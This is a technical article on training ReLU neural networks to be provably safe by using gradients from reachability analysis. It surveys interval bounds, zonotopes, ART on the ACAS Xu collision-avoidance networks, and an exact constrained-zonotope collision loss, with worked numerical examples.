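# Training ReLU Networks to Avoid Unsafe Outputs with Gradients from Reachability Analysis

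## Unsafe outputs and reachable sets

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers, the input, into another, the output. Its weights and biases are adjustable numbers that determine which function it computes. Training changes them step by step to reduce the loss, a measure of error. The gradient, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and bias, determines the direction of each step. Engineers would like to use neural networks to control robots and vehicles, where a low average error is not enough because some outputs must never occur for any input the machine could receive.

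Reachability analysis can check a requirement of this kind for infinitely many inputs at once. It computes the reachable set, which is the set of all outputs the network can produce from a given set of inputs. If the reachable set contains no forbidden outputs, the network is safe for every input in the original set. Most work in the field stops at that yes-or-no answer. Training with reachable sets also uses the result to correct the network. When the reachable set overlaps the forbidden outputs, the training procedure expresses the overlap as a number, computes the gradient of that number, and adjusts the weights until the overlap is gone.

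### The problem

Chung and Kousik (2025), in *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*, state the task as follows. Someone supplies an input set $Z$, an unsafe region $U$ in the output space, and a network $\xi$ whose size and layout stay fixed. Find weights and biases such that

$$P \cap U = \emptyset, \qquad \text{where } P = \{\xi(x) : x \in Z\}.$$

Here $P$ is the reachable set, and its intersection with $U$ is the collision set. The network is safe exactly when the collision set is empty. Every point in the collision set is the output of at least one counterexample, which is an input in $Z$ with an unsafe output.

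The networks in question are ReLU networks. Starting from the input $x_0$, a ReLU network with $d$ layers computes

$$v_i = W_i x_{i-1} + w_i, \qquad x_i = \max(v_i, 0) \qquad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, d-1,$$

$$x_d = W_d x_{d-1} + w_d.$$

The matrices $W_i$ hold the weights, and the vectors $w_i$ hold the biases. The function $\max(x, 0)$, called the rectified linear unit or ReLU, is applied to each entry separately, and each entry it is applied to is a neuron. The last layer has no ReLU.

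Such a network is piecewise affine because each ReLU either passes its argument through unchanged or returns zero. When the choice is fixed for every neuron, the network is a chain of affine maps (a matrix product plus a constant), which is itself affine. The inputs that share one on/off pattern form a region with flat sides, since each neuron switches where an affine expression crosses zero. For a single layer, these switching boundaries are hyperplanes. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, recall the classical bound that a layer with $m$ neurons and $n$ inputs has at most $2^m$ regions, and at most on the order of $m^n$.

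If the input set is a polytope (a bounded convex body with flat sides), the reachable set is a finite union of polytopes, one for each on/off pattern of the neurons that occurs. The union is usually not convex. A simple example of these patterns is the two-neuron network $y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. Only the left term is on for positive $x$ and only the right term for negative $x$, so the network computes the absolute value.

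As stated, the problem has a trivial solution, which is to set $W_d = 0$ and choose $w_d$ outside $U$. The network then outputs $w_d$ for every input, so its reachable set is a single safe point. Such a network is useless, since a controller, for example, would give the same steering command on every road. Chung and Kousik dismiss the solution for this reason, and add that it may not exist when some of the weights have to keep certain values.

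Training therefore needs another aim besides an empty collision set. *Constrained Feedforward Neural Network Training via Reachability Analysis* (Chung, Dai and colleagues, 2021) poses training as minimising an ordinary task loss, such as the squared distance to known correct outputs, subject to the collision set being empty. A gradient method then uses both a task loss and a safety loss, which can conflict. Suppose the task is to reproduce $2|x|$ for $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, and outputs from 1.5 to 3 are unsafe. The correct outputs are unsafe wherever $|x| \ge 0.75$, so every safe network must give wrong outputs for those inputs.

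### Why sampled points prove nothing

The obvious way to build a safety loss is to sample inputs from $Z$, run the network on each, and add a penalty whenever an output lands in $U$. This doesn't require computing a reachable set and, as Chung and Kousik acknowledge, is fast and easy to implement, but it gives no guarantee for inputs that weren't sampled.

How badly it can go wrong is easy to see with three neurons. Take

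$$s(x) = 500\,\big(\text{ReLU}(x - 0.001) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.005) + \text{ReLU}(x - 0.009)\big)$$

on the interval from $-1$ to $1$. This function is zero everywhere except for a spike between 0.001 and 0.009, where it climbs to 2. Let the outputs from 1.5 to 3 be unsafe again. A grid of 201 evenly spaced samples has a point at 0 and the next at 0.01, so every sampled output is zero. The penalty is zero too, and so is its gradient: training has nothing to correct. Random samples are not much better. The unsafe inputs fill a thousandth of the interval, and a thousand random draws miss them all with a probability of about 37%.

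A finer grid would catch this spike but miss a narrower one. Grids also become impractical as the number of inputs grows, since 201 points along each of six axes make about 66 trillion samples. A grid could serve as a proof if it came with a bound on how fast the output can change between neighbouring samples, but such a bound already applies to a set of inputs rather than to individual samples.

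One can also search for bad inputs by following the gradient of the output towards the unsafe region. This finds many errors that random sampling misses. However, Sälzer and Lange (2022) note in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that neither such attacks nor testing can guarantee the absence of errors. Retraining on counterexamples found by a verifier uses better information, but it still corrects only single points, and Chung and Kousik warn of a "whack-a-mole" problem in which fixing some samples breaks others.

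### Why exact verification is hard

In principle, a program could settle the question exactly by checking, for each on/off pattern, whether some input in $Z$ produces that pattern and an output in $U$. When the sets are flat-sided, each check is a linear program (LP), the minimisation of a linear function under linear constraints, which computers can solve in polynomial time. But a network with 300 neurons has up to $2^{300}$ patterns, around $10^{90}$. Although most never occur, no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

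Such a method probably does not exist, because the problem is NP-complete. This means that a computer can check a "yes" answer quickly, but the problem is at least as hard as every other problem with that property. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves any NP-complete problem. The claim of NP-completeness goes back to *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a solver of the same name. Sälzer and Lange found and repaired two gaps in the original proof. It lacked a bound on how many digits the guessed counterexample might need, and a component meant to force inputs close to 0 or 1 also accepted every value in between.

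Their version of the hardness proof needs only one hidden layer, and it uses the absolute-value network from above. It starts from 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem: given $n$ true/false variables and a list of clauses, each of which demands that at least one of three variables has a stated value, can all the clauses hold at once? Give the network one input $x_i$ in $[0, 1]$ per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For each variable, add the term

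$$\text{ReLU}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - x_i\right) + \text{ReLU}\left(x_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) = \left|x_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|,$$

which reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 and at 1. For each clause, subtract one further ReLU that is zero at such a 0/1 input exactly when the clause holds. The output can then reach $n/2$ only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and no clause fails. Declare the output $n/2$ unsafe, and any program that decides whether the network is safe also solves 3SAT.

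The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that replacing them all with the identity function reduces the question to a single LP. Sälzer and Lange prove that it can also be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound. Other restrictions help very little. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that the problem is NP-complete even for deep networks only four neurons wide with a single input between 0 and 1. Froese and colleagues show that the opposite question, whether every input is safe, is coNP-hard (the counterpart of NP-hard for complementary problems) for networks with two layers and one output, for any input set that contains an open region.

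*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no exact verifier can run in expected polynomial time on every network, even after independent random noise with a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$ is added to every weight and bias. The difficulty of exact verification therefore does not always depend on perfectly aligned weights.

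These results all concern worst cases. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard, and *Reluplex* already reported proofs about networks with 300 ReLUs each, intended for use on board aircraft. During training, though, the weights change at every step and the reachable set changes with them, so a loss built on the exact set requires repeating at least part of this computation many times.

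### Enclosures and zonotopes

Instead of computing the reachable set exactly, a verifier can compute an enclosure, a simpler set that contains the reachable set but may be larger. This takes less computation. If the enclosure does not overlap the unsafe region, neither does the reachable set, so the network is safe. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024) verify networks this way in polynomial time in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*. If the enclosure does overlap the unsafe region, the network may be unsafe, or the overlap may be a false alarm that lies entirely outside the reachable set.

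The simplest enclosure is a box, with one interval for each output. A more flexible one is the zonotope, a centre $c$ plus a sum of line segments, the generators:

$$\{\, c + G z : -1 \le z_j \le 1 \text{ for every } j \,\}.$$

The columns of the matrix $G$ are the generators and the numbers $z_j$ are their coefficients. Zonotopes suit neural networks because their image under an affine layer can be computed exactly with little computation. The map $x \mapsto Wx + w$ sends the centre to $Wc + w$ and the generator matrix to $WG$, and leaves the coefficients unchanged. The representation therefore preserves the link between outputs that depend on the same coefficient.

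A limitation of zonotopes is that the intersection of two is generally not a zonotope, and the collision set is an intersection. Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, and intersecting it with another usually destroys that symmetry.

Constrained zonotopes remove the limitation by making the coefficients satisfy linear equations as well:

$$\{\, c + G z : -1 \le z_j \le 1 \text{ for every } j,\ A z = b \,\}.$$

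Raghuraman and Koeln (2020) show how the equations restrict a zonotope with a small example in *Set operations and order reductions for constrained zonotopes*. Their zonotope has its centre at the origin and the generators $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 2)$, and they keep only the part where $3x_1 + x_2 \le 3$. In terms of the coefficients, $3x_1 + x_2$ equals $3z_1 + 5z_2$, which ranges from $-8$ to $8$. They add a third coefficient, $z_3$, whose generator is zero, and impose the equation $3z_1 + 5z_2 + 5.5z_3 = -2.5$. Since $z_3$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, $3z_1 + 5z_2$ can now take only values from $-8$ to $3$, which cuts off one corner of the zonotope. With enough such cuts, a constrained zonotope can represent any bounded convex polytope.

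The affine map works as before, with $A$ and $b$ unchanged. The intersection follows from asking when a point belongs to two sets at once. It must have coefficients $z_1$ that are valid in one set, coefficients $z_2$ that are valid in the other, and the same position under both descriptions, $c_1 + G_1 z_1 = c_2 + G_2 z_2$. Stacking these conditions gives

$$\begin{bmatrix} A_1 & 0 \\ 0 & A_2 \\ G_1 & -G_2 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} z_1 \\ z_2 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} b_1 \\ b_2 \\ c_2 - c_1 \end{bmatrix},$$

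which are the equations of a new constrained zonotope with centre $c_1$ and generators $G_1$, padded with zeros for the coefficients $z_2$. The two sets are disjoint exactly when no coefficients between $-1$ and $1$ solve this system, and an LP can decide that.

Neither kind of set survives a ReLU, which bends a convex set into several pieces. A program can keep a list of constrained zonotopes, one per piece, and stay exact, or it can enclose the bent set in a single zonotope and accept some surplus. (Hybrid zonotopes, which add coefficients that can only be $-1$ or $1$, hold all the pieces in one object.)

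### One network, three reachable sets

Return to $y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, with $x$ between $-1$ and $1$ and the unsafe region $[1.5, 3]$.

The exact method splits the input set at zero. The network computes $y = x$ on the right half and $y = -x$ on the left half, and each half yields the outputs $[0, 1]$. Written as zonotopes, the output set is $0.5 + 0.5t$ and the unsafe region is $2.25 + 0.75u$, with $t$ and $u$ between $-1$ and $1$. The network is safe because no values of $t$ and $u$ make the two expressions equal, since the first is at most 1 and the second is at least 1.5.

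Interval arithmetic bounds each term separately. $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ each lie in $[0, 1]$, so the bound on their sum is $[0, 2]$. But an output of 2 would require $x$ to be both 1 and $-1$. The false alarm occurs because the intervals don't include the fact that both terms depend on the same $x$.

For the zonotope, Koller and colleagues replace the ReLU by a straight line plus an error. The line has the same slope as the one joining the ends of the graph, here $(1 - 0)/2 = 0.5$. The difference between $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $0.5x$ is 0 at $x = 0$ and 0.5 at both ends, so $\text{ReLU}(x)$ lies within $0.5x + 0.25 \pm 0.25$. Similarly, $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ lies within $-0.5x + 0.25 \pm 0.25$. Adding the two cancels the terms in $x$ and leaves $0.5 \pm 0.5$, which is $[0, 1]$ again, with no false alarm.

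Intervals can also give tighter bounds than zonotopes. Changing the sign in the output layer gives $y = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$, which equals $x$. Intervals give the exact reachable set, $[-1, 1]$. The zonotope gives $x$ plus or minus 0.5, or $[-1.5, 1.5]$, and now touches the unsafe region. It is looser because the line-plus-error enclosure admits negative values, which no ReLU can produce. Koller and colleagues describe zonotope enclosures as significantly tighter than interval bounds. That is plausible for deep networks with many shared dependencies, but it does not hold for every network.

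A false alarm does more damage in training than in a one-off check, because it changes the weights. Suppose a safety loss uses the interval enclosure of the absolute-value network, and training may only scale the output, to $y = a\,\text{ReLU}(x) + a\,\text{ReLU}(-x)$. The enclosure is $[0, 2a]$, so the alarm stops only when $a$ drops below 0.75, although the network is safe for any positive $a$ below 1.5, including the original $a = 1$.

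## 2018 to 2020: the first gradients from over-approximated output sets

The first researchers to train networks through reachable sets used over-approximated output sets, despite the false alarms, because the bounds of such a set are explicit formulas in the weights. These formulas contain only matrix products, absolute values and maxima, which have derivatives almost everywhere, so the software that differentiates an ordinary loss can also differentiate the bounds.

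Most of this early work concerned image classifiers. A classifier outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Barely noticeable pixel changes can alter the prediction, so researchers wanted proofs that no change of at most $\epsilon$ per pixel does so. In this reachability problem, the input set is the box of all images within $\epsilon$ of a given image, and the unsafe region contains every output in which a wrong class outscores the right one. Certified training minimizes a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss over such an input set.

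### Differentiating an interval bound

The simplest bound comes from interval arithmetic. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each box by its centre $\mu$ and its radius $r$, which is half the width along each axis. An affine layer with weights $W$ and biases $w$ turns them into

$$\mu' = W\mu + w, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

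where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A deviation in one input can push an output up or down depending on the sign of the weight, and in the worst case all deviations push the same way, so the signs drop out. The ReLU never decreases, so it's enough to apply it to the two ends of each interval, $\mu' - r'$ and $\mu' + r'$, and then compute the new centre and radius.

Now let the unsafe region be a half-space, the set of outputs $y$ with $c^\top y > b$. The largest value of $c^\top y - b$ over the final box is

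$$B = c^\top \mu + |c|^\top r - b.$$

If $B \le 0$, the network is safe. Otherwise, training can use $\max(B, 0)$ as a safety loss. Its gradient with respect to the weights is computed by applying the chain rule backward through the centres and radii of all the layers.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *ART*, give a network small enough to follow by hand. A car's radar reports an object's relative speed $v$ (positive when the object is approaching) and its angle $\theta$. The network computes

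$$q_1 = \text{ReLU}(v + 0.5\theta), \qquad q_2 = \text{ReLU}(v - \theta),$$

$$y_1 = q_1 - q_2, \qquad y_2 = 0.5\,q_1 + q_2,$$

and the car reports the object if $y_1$ is larger and ignores it if $y_2$ is larger. It must not ignore objects ahead of it that are stationary or approaching, which means inputs with $v$ from 0 to 5 and $\theta$ from 0.5 to 2.5. The unsafe region is $y_2 - y_1 > 0$. With these weights the network is unsafe: at $v = 4$ and $\theta = 1$ the scores are 1.5 for reporting and 5.25 for ignoring.

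The input box has centre $(2.5, 1.5)$ and radius $(2.5, 1)$. The first affine layer maps the centre to $(3.25, 1)$ and the radius to $(3, 3.5)$, which gives the intervals $[0.25, 6.25]$ and $[-2.5, 4.5]$. The ReLU changes only the second interval, to $[0, 4.5]$. After the last layer, $y_1$ lies in $[-4.25, 6.25]$ and $y_2$ in $[0.125, 7.625]$, so $B = 7.625 + 4.25 = 11.875$.

The true maximum of $y_2 - y_1$ is only 6.375, at $v = 5$ and $\theta = 0.5$. Part of the excess comes from the box treating the two scores as independent. The lowest $y_1$ and the highest $y_2$ can't occur together, because the first requires $q_1 = 0.25$ and the second requires $q_1 = 6.25$. Gowal and colleagues remove this part of the excess by merging the requirement with the last layer. In this example, that gives $y_2 - y_1 = -0.5\,q_1 + 2\,q_2$, which is at most $-0.5 \cdot 0.25 + 2 \cdot 4.5 = 8.875$. The remaining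 excess comes from the first layer, since $q_1 = 0.25$ requires $v = 0$ and $q_2 = 4.5$ requires $v = 5$.

A gradient step on the merged bound adjusts weights such as the one connecting $v$ to $q_2$, which is currently 1. The upper end of $q_2$ is five times this weight minus 0.5, and it enters the bound with a factor of 2, so the slope of the bound with respect to the weight is 10. With a learning rate of 0.01, the step lowers the weight to 0.9. If the other weights stay fixed, the bound falls from 8.875 to 7.875. A real step changes all the weights at once. Unlike a step computed from one counterexample, it lowers a bound that holds for every input in the box.

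### Zonotopes and linear programs

*Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) trains networks using abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis that runs a program on simple shapes representing whole sets of values. The paper's system, DiffAI, computes a loss from the worst output in the final shape and differentiates it. DiffAI offers several ways to carry a set through a layer, including intervals and zonotopes, and the more precise ones are slower.

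More precise enclosures take longer to compute. A zonotope with 100 generators needs 101 matrix-vector products per affine layer, while an interval needs two. With the line-plus-error enclosure of a ReLU, every neuron that can be either on or off adds a generator. In *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2019) added layers that adjust the precision of the enclosure inside a network, and trained image classifiers as large as ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100, two standard deep architectures.

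A different enclosure underlies the method of Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*. Suppose the argument $t$ of a ReLU lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$. The graph of the ReLU on this range has a bend at zero. Wong and Kolter replace it by the triangle

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge t, \qquad z \le \frac{u\,(t - l)}{u - l},$$

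the smallest convex set that contains the graph. All three conditions are linear, so finding the worst output in this relaxation is an LP. Solving one LP per image at every training step would still take far too long. But every LP has a companion problem, its dual, and any permitted solution of the dual gives a valid bound on the original, even if it is not the best one. Wong and Kolter write down such a solution with a fixed formula, which a program evaluates in a single pass backwards through the network.

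The backward pass amounts to replacing each uncertain neuron by a straight line. If the neuron raises the quantity to be bounded, the method uses the upper side of the triangle. If the neuron lowers it, the method uses the parallel line through the origin. In the car example, $q_1$ is always on, so it equals $v + 0.5\theta$ and needs no replacement. The argument of $q_2$ runs from $-2.5$ to 4.5, so the upper side of its triangle is $\tfrac{4.5}{7}(v - \theta + 2.5)$. Substituting both into $-0.5\,q_1 + 2\,q_2$ gives approximately

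$$0.786\,v - 1.536\,\theta + 3.214.$$

This is largest over the input box at $v = 5$ and $\theta = 0.5$, where it equals 6.375. The bound equals the true maximum here because the upper side of the triangle touches the ReLU at that corner. In deeper networks, the triangles usually make the bound larger than the true maximum.

Wong and Kolter point out that a certificate of this kind can be used after training to detect every adversarial example among new images, though it also flags some harmless images.

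The main drawback is that the method is slow. The triangles need $l$ and $u$ for each neuron, which the method finds by repeating the same kind of computation for the neurons of each layer in turn. Gowal and colleagues timed the alternatives on a small network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with interval bounds, and two minutes with a later version of Wong and Kolter's method, even though that version uses random projections to reduce computation. They could not run that version on another of their networks, which had 230,000 neurons.

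### How intervals became competitive

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the loosest of these methods, and earlier work had suggested that intervals were too loose to train good classifiers. Gowal and colleagues obtained better results from it with a suitable loss and a gradual schedule. For each image they build a worst-case list of scores $\hat z$, in which the right class has the lower end of its interval and every other class has the upper end of its own. The loss is

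$$L = \kappa\,\ell(z) + (1 - \kappa)\,\ell(\hat z),$$

where $z$ contains the ordinary scores and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. Training starts with $\kappa = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0$, which is plain training on single images. Then $\kappa$ falls slowly to one half while $\epsilon$ rises to its target, so the input boxes grow from points to full size. When Gowal and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered, they found the gradual increase of $\epsilon$ to be necessary.

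They measured success by the verified error rate, the share of test images for which a verifier cannot prove that the answer stays right over the whole input box. To avoid favouring networks trained for a particular bound, they used an exact verifier where possible, with a limit of ten minutes per image. It solves a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an LP in which some variables must be whole numbers. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon = 0.3$, IBP lowered the best verified error from 19.32% to 8.05%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it lowered the error from 78.22% to 67.96% for changes of up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels. For changes of up to 2 levels, the tighter bounds of Wong and colleagues still did better.

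Such loose bounds work well because training on them changes the network until they fit it. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 at 8 levels, intervals alone gave a verified error of 68.44%, within half a percentage point of the exact verifier's result. At 2 levels, intervals gave 55.88% and the exact verifier gave 49.98%, so for about 6% of the test images, the network was right on the whole input box but this could not be verified with intervals.

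A network that agrees closely with its bound isn't necessarily useful, though. Gowal and colleagues also trained a classifier with 1.8 million neurons on small versions of the ImageNet photographs, the largest network anyone had verified with a non-trivial result at the time. Its verified error was 93.87% for changes of a single brightness level, compared with 99.9% for guessing among the 1,000 classes. It misclassified 84.04% of unchanged photographs, while an ordinarily trained network misclassified 48.84%.

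### ART and aircraft collision avoidance

A safety requirement on a controller often covers a large part of the input space, whereas a robustness requirement covers a small box around a single image. Enclosures are much looser over large regions. Lin and colleagues designed ART (Abstraction Refinement-guided Training) for such safety requirements. The user supplies a box of inputs and a condition on the outputs, made of linear inequalities combined with "and", "or" and "not".

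ART's main test case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *DeepSafe* (2017) describes the system's seven inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, its angle and heading relative to the system's own aircraft, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The designers restricted the last two to a few fixed values and trained a separate network for each combination, 45 in all. Each network takes the other five inputs, has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, and outputs a score for each of five advisories, which are either "clear of conflict" or an instruction to turn.

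Verification researchers use ten safety properties for these networks, and each network must satisfy some of them. In Lin and colleagues' version of one property, the network should advise that there is no conflict when the intruder is far away and much slower than the system's own aircraft, whatever the directions of flight. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) note in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* that the input set of such a property is a box in the five input quantities. Of the 45 published networks, 36 violated at least one property and the other 9 were safe.

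ART's correctness loss starts from a single output. It is the distance from that output to the nearest one that satisfies the condition. In the car example, the condition is that $y_1$ exceeds $y_2$, and the distance is $\max\big((y_2 - y_1)/\sqrt{2},\ 0\big)$. For two conditions joined by "and", ART takes the larger of their distances, and for "or" the smaller. The loss of a whole input box is the largest distance in its output enclosure. If this loss is zero, every possible output satisfies the condition and the network is safe. (Strictly, a tie between the two scores also has distance zero, and a small margin would rule it out.)

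The interval enclosure of the car network gives a loss of $11.875/\sqrt{2}$, or about 8.4. Lin and colleagues then cut the input box in half along both axes. The four smaller boxes have losses between $3.125/\sqrt{2}$ and $9.125/\sqrt{2}$. If a real input had caused the original loss, the smaller box containing it would have at least that loss. All four losses are lower, so part of the original loss came from over-approximation. Cutting the box removed some of this error without changing the network.

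ART alternates such cuts with training:

1. Compute the correctness loss of every input box and the ordinary loss on the training data. Stop if the correctness losses are all zero and the ordinary loss is below a chosen limit.
2. Take a gradient step on the sum of all these losses.
3. Pick the boxes with the largest correctness losses and cut each in half. The cut goes across the axis for which the slope of the loss times the width of the box is largest, since a cut there promises the greatest reduction.

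The cuts never weaken the guarantee, because the smaller boxes together still cover the whole input set. On the car network, the loss reached zero after 11 rounds, with 76 boxes.

For ACAS Xu, Lin and colleagues replaced intervals with DeepPoly, a tighter enclosure that bounds each neuron between two affine functions. They cut each input set into as many as 5,000 boxes before the first training step, then cut up to 200 more per round, for at most 100 rounds. Because the original training data were not public, they drew 10,000 random inputs for training and 5,000 for testing, and labelled them with the original networks' outputs. "Accuracy" in their results means agreement with those outputs.

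| Networks | Input sets cut? | Proved safe | Lowest agreement | Mean agreement | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 unsafe | Yes | 100% | 90.38% | 96.10% | 98.70% |
| 36 unsafe | No | 94.44% | 87.88% | 94.45% | 98.22% |
| 9 already safe | Yes | 100% | 93.82% | 96.25% | 99.92% |
| 9 already safe | No | 88.89% | 86.32% | 94.29% | 99.92% |

ART produced a provably safe version of every network, in 69 seconds on average. This is a strong result for networks with 300 ReLUs, given how long exact verification can take in the worst case. Cutting the input sets helped less than the emphasis on it in *ART* suggests. Without any cuts, training took 58 seconds and produced provably safe versions of 34 of the 36 unsafe networks and 8 of the 9 safe ones, as calculated from the percentages. The cuts accounted for the remaining three networks and about two points of mean agreement.

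An unsafe network gives some wrong advisories, and a corrected network should disagree with any that appear among the test labels. Lin and colleagues therefore used the nine safe networks to measure how much accuracy is lost in obtaining the guarantee. The mean agreement with the test labels was 96.25%, so about one random situation in 27 received a different advisory, although nothing needed correcting. Training on only 10,000 samples may explain some of these changes. The figures also don't show whether the changed advisories would make flying less safe in ways the ten properties don't cover.

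Lin and colleagues also tried training eight of the networks on individual points. One experiment used 5,000 points sampled from the properties' input sets, and another used counterexamples from the verifier ReluVal. Both used the same distance as a loss and kept the original training data to preserve accuracy. In most cases the networks still violated the properties, and accuracy often fell sharply. The counterexample runs stopped improving within 20 rounds.

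A second test shows that ART can also get stuck in a local minimum. The network has six inputs and three hidden layers of 50, 128 and 50 neurons, and predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. Of 500 safety properties, each concerning a margin around one data point, the published network satisfied 328. ART reached 481 before it got stuck, with 96.83% accuracy against 99.87% for the published network. Without cutting the input sets, it reached only 420, and accuracy fell to 86.3%. Cutting made a much larger difference here than on ACAS Xu.

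### Safe networks that an enclosure rules out

A network can be safe and still have a large loss under any of these methods. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) observes that any network can be rewritten so that abstract interpretation loses most of its precision. An easy way is to add two neurons that cancel, $M\,\text{ReLU}(x) - M\,\text{ReLU}(x)$, which leaves the output unchanged. But for $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, interval arithmetic assigns the pair the range $[-M, M]$, so a large enough $M$ causes a false alarm for any safe network.

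In training, such a false alarm pushes the weights towards networks that can be proved safe using the enclosure, and the best network for the task may not be among them. Koller and colleagues call this over-regularisation, meaning the safety loss constrains the weights so strongly that ordinary performance suffers. The ImageNet classifier's poor performance is consistent with this, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of loose bounds from the effect of robustness itself.

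Smaller input boxes reduce the problem because the error of an enclosure shrinks with the set it encloses. If a box is small enough that every neuron is either always on or always off, the network is affine there, and a zonotope gives the exact reachable set. ART therefore cuts its input boxes into smaller ones, and its guarantee still holds. However, the number of boxes needed grows quickly with the number of inputs. Spread evenly over the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, 5,000 boxes allow only five or six slices per axis. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and halving the range of each pixel once would create $2^{784}$ boxes, about $10^{236}$. Cutting only along a few important axes avoids most of these boxes but leaves the remaining ones wide along the other axes. This makes ART better suited to controllers with a handful of inputs than to image classifiers.

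SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the growing number of boxes by enclosing one smaller region of the input set and training on the worst case there. Its bounds are tighter and constrain the weights less, but its loss no longer covers the full input set. If the region misses the only unsafe inputs, as the grid of samples missed the spike between 0.001 and 0.009, the loss can be zero for an unsafe network. SABR therefore needs a separate verifier after training.

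The results of Gowal and colleagues and of Lin and colleagues were records or firsts at the time, but certified training has since advanced. By 2024, Koller and colleagues credited the best robustness results to training on smaller sets, as in SABR. They noted that verifying the resulting networks relied on branch and bound, which repeatedly splits the problem into simpler cases and can take exponential time. Their own method uses the full input set and assigns a gradient to every output in a zonotope. It aims to produce networks that a polynomial-time verifier can check without splitting.

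## 2021: exact reachable sets and a collision loss from a linear program

In 2021, Chung and colleagues avoided the false alarms caused by enclosures by computing the reachable set exactly, as a list of constrained zonotopes. Each training step recomputes this list, solves a linear program for each zonotope to measure its overlap with the unsafe region, and differentiates the result with respect to the network's weights and biases.

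### Splitting a ReLU layer exactly

An affine layer maps one constrained zonotope to another, so only the ReLU is difficult. Suppose the inputs to a layer's $n$ ReLUs form the set of all points $c + Gz$, where $z$ has entries between $-1$ and $1$ and satisfies $Az = b$. Chung and colleagues go through all $2^n$ on/off patterns. For each pattern, they keep the part of the set where the inputs are at least zero for "on" neurons and at most zero for "off" neurons. There, the ReLU leaves the "on" entries unchanged and replaces the "off" entries with zero, so they zero the "off" rows of $c$ and $G$. The union of the resulting pieces is the layer's output set.

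Each neuron requires one cut. The cut uses the construction of Raghuraman and Koeln, which adds a coefficient with a zero generator and one equation. Let $s_j = -1$ if neuron $j$ is on and $s_j = 1$ if it is off. The new coefficient $t_j$ must satisfy

$$s_j\,(c_j + G_j z) = -d_j\,(1 + t_j), \qquad d_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_k |G_{jk}| - s_j c_j\Big),$$

where $c_j + G_j z$ is the neuron's argument. Since $t_j$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, the right-hand side ranges from $-2d_j$ to 0. The upper limit gives the argument the required sign. The lower limit is the smallest value the left-hand side could take anyway, so the equation removes nothing else.

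For $\text{ReLU}(x)$ with $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, the centre is 0, the generator is 1 and $d = 0.5$. In the "on" piece, $z = 0.5(1 + t)$, which runs from 0 to 1, and the output is $z$. In the "off" piece, $z$ runs from $-1$ to 0 and the output is always 0. Together the two pieces give $[0, 1]$, which is the correct output range.

The explanation above assumes that $d_j$ is not negative, but $d_j$ can be negative when a neuron is never in the chosen state. Suppose a neuron's argument lies between $-3$ and $-1$, so it is always off and its "on" piece should be empty. With $c = -2$ and $G = 1$, the formula gives $d = -0.5$ and the equation becomes $z = 1.5 - 0.5t$. One solution remains, $z = t = 1$, so the piece contains the output $-1$, which no ReLU can produce. Raghuraman and Koeln rule this case out by requiring the set to meet the boundary of the half-space, but Chung and colleagues omit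 this condition from their proposition.

The omission can't make the method miss an unsafe output, because it only adds points to the computed set. But it can cause false alarms, which the method is meant to avoid. The remedy is to compute the range of each neuron's argument first, then split only the neurons whose argument can take both negative and positive values. *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) does this in a version of the same split.

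### A linear program that measures the overlap

The method then intersects each output piece with the unsafe region, which must also be a constrained zonotope, by stacking the equations of both sets as before. The stacked system is $Az = b$, where $z$ contains all the coefficients of both sets.

The sets overlap if this system has a solution with every coefficient between $-1$ and $1$. A yes-or-no answer has no slope to train on, so Chung and colleagues compute how large the coefficients have to be:

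$$\text{minimise } v \quad \text{subject to} \quad Az = b, \quad -v \le z_j \le v \ \text{ for every } j.$$

The smallest value, $v^*$, is at most 1 when the sets share a point and greater than 1 when they are disjoint. The LP has a solution whenever the equations do, even for disjoint sets, because the coefficients may exceed 1. The loss for the piece is

$$\ell = 1 - v^*.$$

This collision loss is positive when the sets overlap in more than their boundaries, zero when they just touch, and negative when they are apart. The network is safe if the loss is negative for every piece.

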